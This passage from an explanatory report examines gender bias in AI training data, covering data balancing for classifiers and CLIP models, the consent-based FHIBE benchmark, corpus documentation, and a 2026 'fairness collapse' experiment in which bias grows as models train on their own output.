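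Balancing may still have some effect. On COCO, correct guesses from the model's output fell by 7 points, which matters to anyone who cares more about the output than about amplification. But balancing also reduced COCO from 22,826 training pictures to 6,156 and made the model less accurate, so the two COCO rows differ in more than gender balance.

The measure may inflate the difference. The second network was given the true labels as yes or no, but the model's output as detailed scores. A score can reveal gender without affecting any answer, for example if "handbag" scores slightly higher for women in pictures where the model correctly reports no handbag. The experiment is good evidence that hidden cues survive balancing, but weaker evidence about how much stereotyping they cause.

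Wang and colleagues also tried to remove signs of gender inside the model during training. This reduced amplification by 53 to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. For these models, it worked better than balancing the labels.

### Balancing data for CLIP

A much larger test came from Google DeepMind. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP-style models, each on a billion image-caption pairs, with and without balancing. They distinguish two kinds of bias in data:

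representation bias = the largest gap between a group's share and its target share

association bias = the largest gap between how often a label applies to a group and how often it applies to everyone else

In the two-by-two table, balancing gender reduces the representation bias from 10 points to 0, with equal shares as the target, but the association bias for the label "under 40" stays at 40 points.

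The team balanced perceived gender and removed its links with occupations. In some runs it also removed gender's links with related things such as computers and briefcases, because a model might learn to connect men with an occupation through those objects. This helps with hidden cues, but only those that someone thinks to list.

To test representation bias, the researchers measured whether each model matched 8,000 ImageNet pictures more closely to "man" or "woman". Most of the pictures give no reason to prefer either. Balancing moved the models closer to favoring neither word, and including the related objects moved them closer still. Balancing also weakened the association between gender and occupation, but including the related objects made that result worse. The researchers think the extra requirements conflicted with the original ones, since the balancing procedure can't always satisfy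 them all.

The team also trained some models on original data first and balanced data later, and others in the reverse order. A model's general preference for "man" or "woman" depended mostly on the data it saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Its associations between gender and occupations depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of the order.

A short final stage of training on balanced data can correct a model's overall preference while leaving most of its stereotypes about jobs in place. Post-training had a similar effect on the OLMo language models. Biderman and colleagues propose adjusting the mix of data during training as soon as a bias appears. The CLIP results suggest that early adjustment would be worthwhile for associations such as these stereotypes.

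Balancing tended to make the models better at recognizing what a picture shows but worse at matching pictures with captions. A newer model design and stricter data filtering seemed to remove the decline in matching. However, the filtering dropped picture-caption pairs with low similarity scores, and Hong and colleagues found this kind of filtering to be skewed. Developers who both balance and filter their data should check the balance again after filtering.

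Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but can't ensure fair behavior by itself. They studied gender and occupation, so the experiment doesn't show how well balancing would work for age and gender together.

### FHIBE, a collection made with consent

Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) from pictures of people who had agreed to take part, and described it in *Nature* in November 2025. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) contrasts it with collections of web pictures, whose makers mostly didn't ask or pay the people shown. FHIBE took three years to make and has more than 10,000 pictures of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, participants received information about the project and its risks before they agreed.

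Participants described their own identity, so an auditor can tell a model's mistakes from an annotator's. A collection with self-reported ages could also show whether FairFace and DeepFace underestimate women's ages, a question the LAION-5B audit left open.

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a collection that tests how models perform across different people, cameras and surroundings. Recording all three matters because their effects can be hard to separate. If most pictures of one group come from cheap phones in poor light, a model's errors on that group may be due more to the camera and lighting than to the people.

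FHIBE is far too small to replace a web dataset. The cleaned version of LAION-5B has about 550,000 image-text pairs for every picture in FHIBE. A developer could use FHIBE to adjust a finished model, but would then need other pictures to test it.

FHIBE's size also limits the tests. It includes almost 2,000 people, an average of about 24 per country or region. If a model is right about 70% of 24 people, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Around five pictures of each person help less than five times as many people would, because a model that fails on one picture of someone is likely to fail on the others. FHIBE can reveal differences between large groups such as women and men, but for older women in a single country it could detect only a severe fault.

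FHIBE also cannot show how skewed the web is, because its participants volunteered. Developers can use it to test models, but they would still need to know what is in their training data.

### Documentation and contributors

Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting a web corpus at three levels: where the text comes from, what it contains, and what the filters removed. For C4, the first level showed that 51.3% of a sample of pages came from computers in the United States. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many. (A page's host can be in a different country from its author.)

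The third level is the most useful for studying filters and the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's word list only because they had the text from before it was applied. Rebuilding the corpus costs thousands of dollars even with the published software, so they released three versions of it. Stranisci and colleagues ask developers to publish how often each filter flags text about different groups.

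The time it takes is a poor reason to skip this documentation. OpenAI counted the words in hundreds of millions of captions before and after filtering in only a few minutes, and the counts were enough to confirm the skew. Developers still have to correct a skew once it is documented, but without documentation they may not know which pictures to reweight.

Guilbeault and colleagues propose more equal representation among the people who contribute data. This might help with subjects that women and men write about differently. It would help less with stereotypes that both share, since women choosing pictures for web pages may also pick young women and older men. Bailey and colleagues' comparison of web and medical text suggests the same.

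### How model output returns as training data

Crawlers collect the text and pictures from AI models that people publish on web pages. This began before chatbots. C4's largest single source is Google's patent site, which translates foreign patents into English by machine. Up to about a tenth of the patents in C4 may be such translations, according to Dodge and colleagues. Developers also generate training material on purpose, for example to supply the older women missing from the two-by-two table.

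If a model amplifies a skew and the next model learns from its output, the skew can grow with each round. Take the hypothetical model that moves every share half as far again from an even split, and start with pictures of engineers of whom 40% are women:

| Women in the training pictures | Each model learns only from the last one's pictures | Half of the pictures are always the original ones |
|---|---|---|
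| Start | 40% | 40% |
| After 1 round | 35% | 37.5% |
| After 2 rounds | 27.5% | 35.6% |
| After 3 rounds | 16.3% | 34.2% |
| After many rounds | 0% | 30% |

Keeping the original pictures in the training data slows the growth of the skew and eventually stops it. A model that copied its data exactly would stay at 40% in both columns, so synthetic data alone doesn't make a skew grow. Stable Diffusion amplified the skew more with short prompts than with its own training captions, so pictures that people make with short prompts and post online are the greater concern.

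### The "fairness collapse" experiment

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin tested such a loop with text. They trained a small language model (Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters) on 27,752 human-written biographies, equally divided among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training data for the next round.

The researchers produced the new texts in two ways. In "seeded" generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest. In "few-shot" generation, it received three real biographies and wrote a complete new one. The researchers also compared two ways of training. In "recursive" training, they kept training the same model from round to round. In "iterative" training, they restarted each round from an early version of the model, so only the text carried over.

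After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, the researchers subtracted its accuracy for women from its accuracy for men. They then combined the results:

overall gap = √(average of the squared gaps)

Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from canceling out, but it also means that a few professions with large gaps dominate the result.

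| Round | Recursive, seeded | Recursive, few-shot | Iterative, seeded | Iterative, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in every version at first, and in three of the four it was still clearly larger after five rounds. Some of the growth followed stereotypes. In the recursive seeded version, the model recognized female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses at the start and 43 points more often at the end. For professors, the advantage for men grew from 22 to 31 points. But the gap for interior designers shrank, and the gap for fashion and other models changed direction more than once, so some of the movement is probably noise.

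Proskurina and colleagues call this "fairness collapse" because, they argue, bias grows before the better-known model collapse, in which models that learn from their own output lose rare words and ideas and then get worse in general. The first rounds support this argument. In round 1 of the recursive seeded version, the gap rose by 2.7 points, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.2. But the largest jump in the gap came in round 4, and by then the model was already visibly worse, with its MMLU score down from 42% to 34%.

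They also point out that the model got better at predicting its training text as the bias grew. This is weak evidence that the model was working well, because they measured prediction in each round on that round's synthetic text, which may simply have become more predictable.

Other bias tests gave mixed results. In the recursive seeded version, the score on the SoFA benchmark doubled, but the preference for stereotyped sentences on CrowS-Pairs rose from 57.8% to 61.3% and then fell to 55.6%.

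### When a skew grows and when it doesn't

The recursive few-shot version ended at 13.5, almost where it began, but the model had become less capable. Its accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80% to 72%, and its MMLU score fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. A general decline like this can narrow the gap between women and men by making the model less accurate for both, so the final figure doesn't mean the model had become fair again.

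Earlier research that Proskurina and colleagues summarize found that keeping enough human-written data in the training set prevents or softens model collapse. That research concerned output quality, so it is only indirect evidence that human data also limits bias. The experiment with biographies suggests that the kind of human data matters as well. Nearly half of each seeded text was human-written, yet the gap still grew. The human text supplied only the openings, and the model wrote every ending. Including complete human biographies alongside the synthetic ones would have given the next model some endings without the first model's stereotypes.

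Restarting the model each round made the gap grow less steadily in the seeded version, but not in the few-shot one. Since the gap grew in both, the synthetic text seems to carry much of the bias from one round to the next.

Real web datasets differ from this experiment in ways that could help or hurt. They still contain a lot of human material, and their synthetic material comes from many models, most far larger than the one in the study. Post-training has also made some chatbots write about more women than their training text did, so their output could push the next model's gender balance toward women instead.
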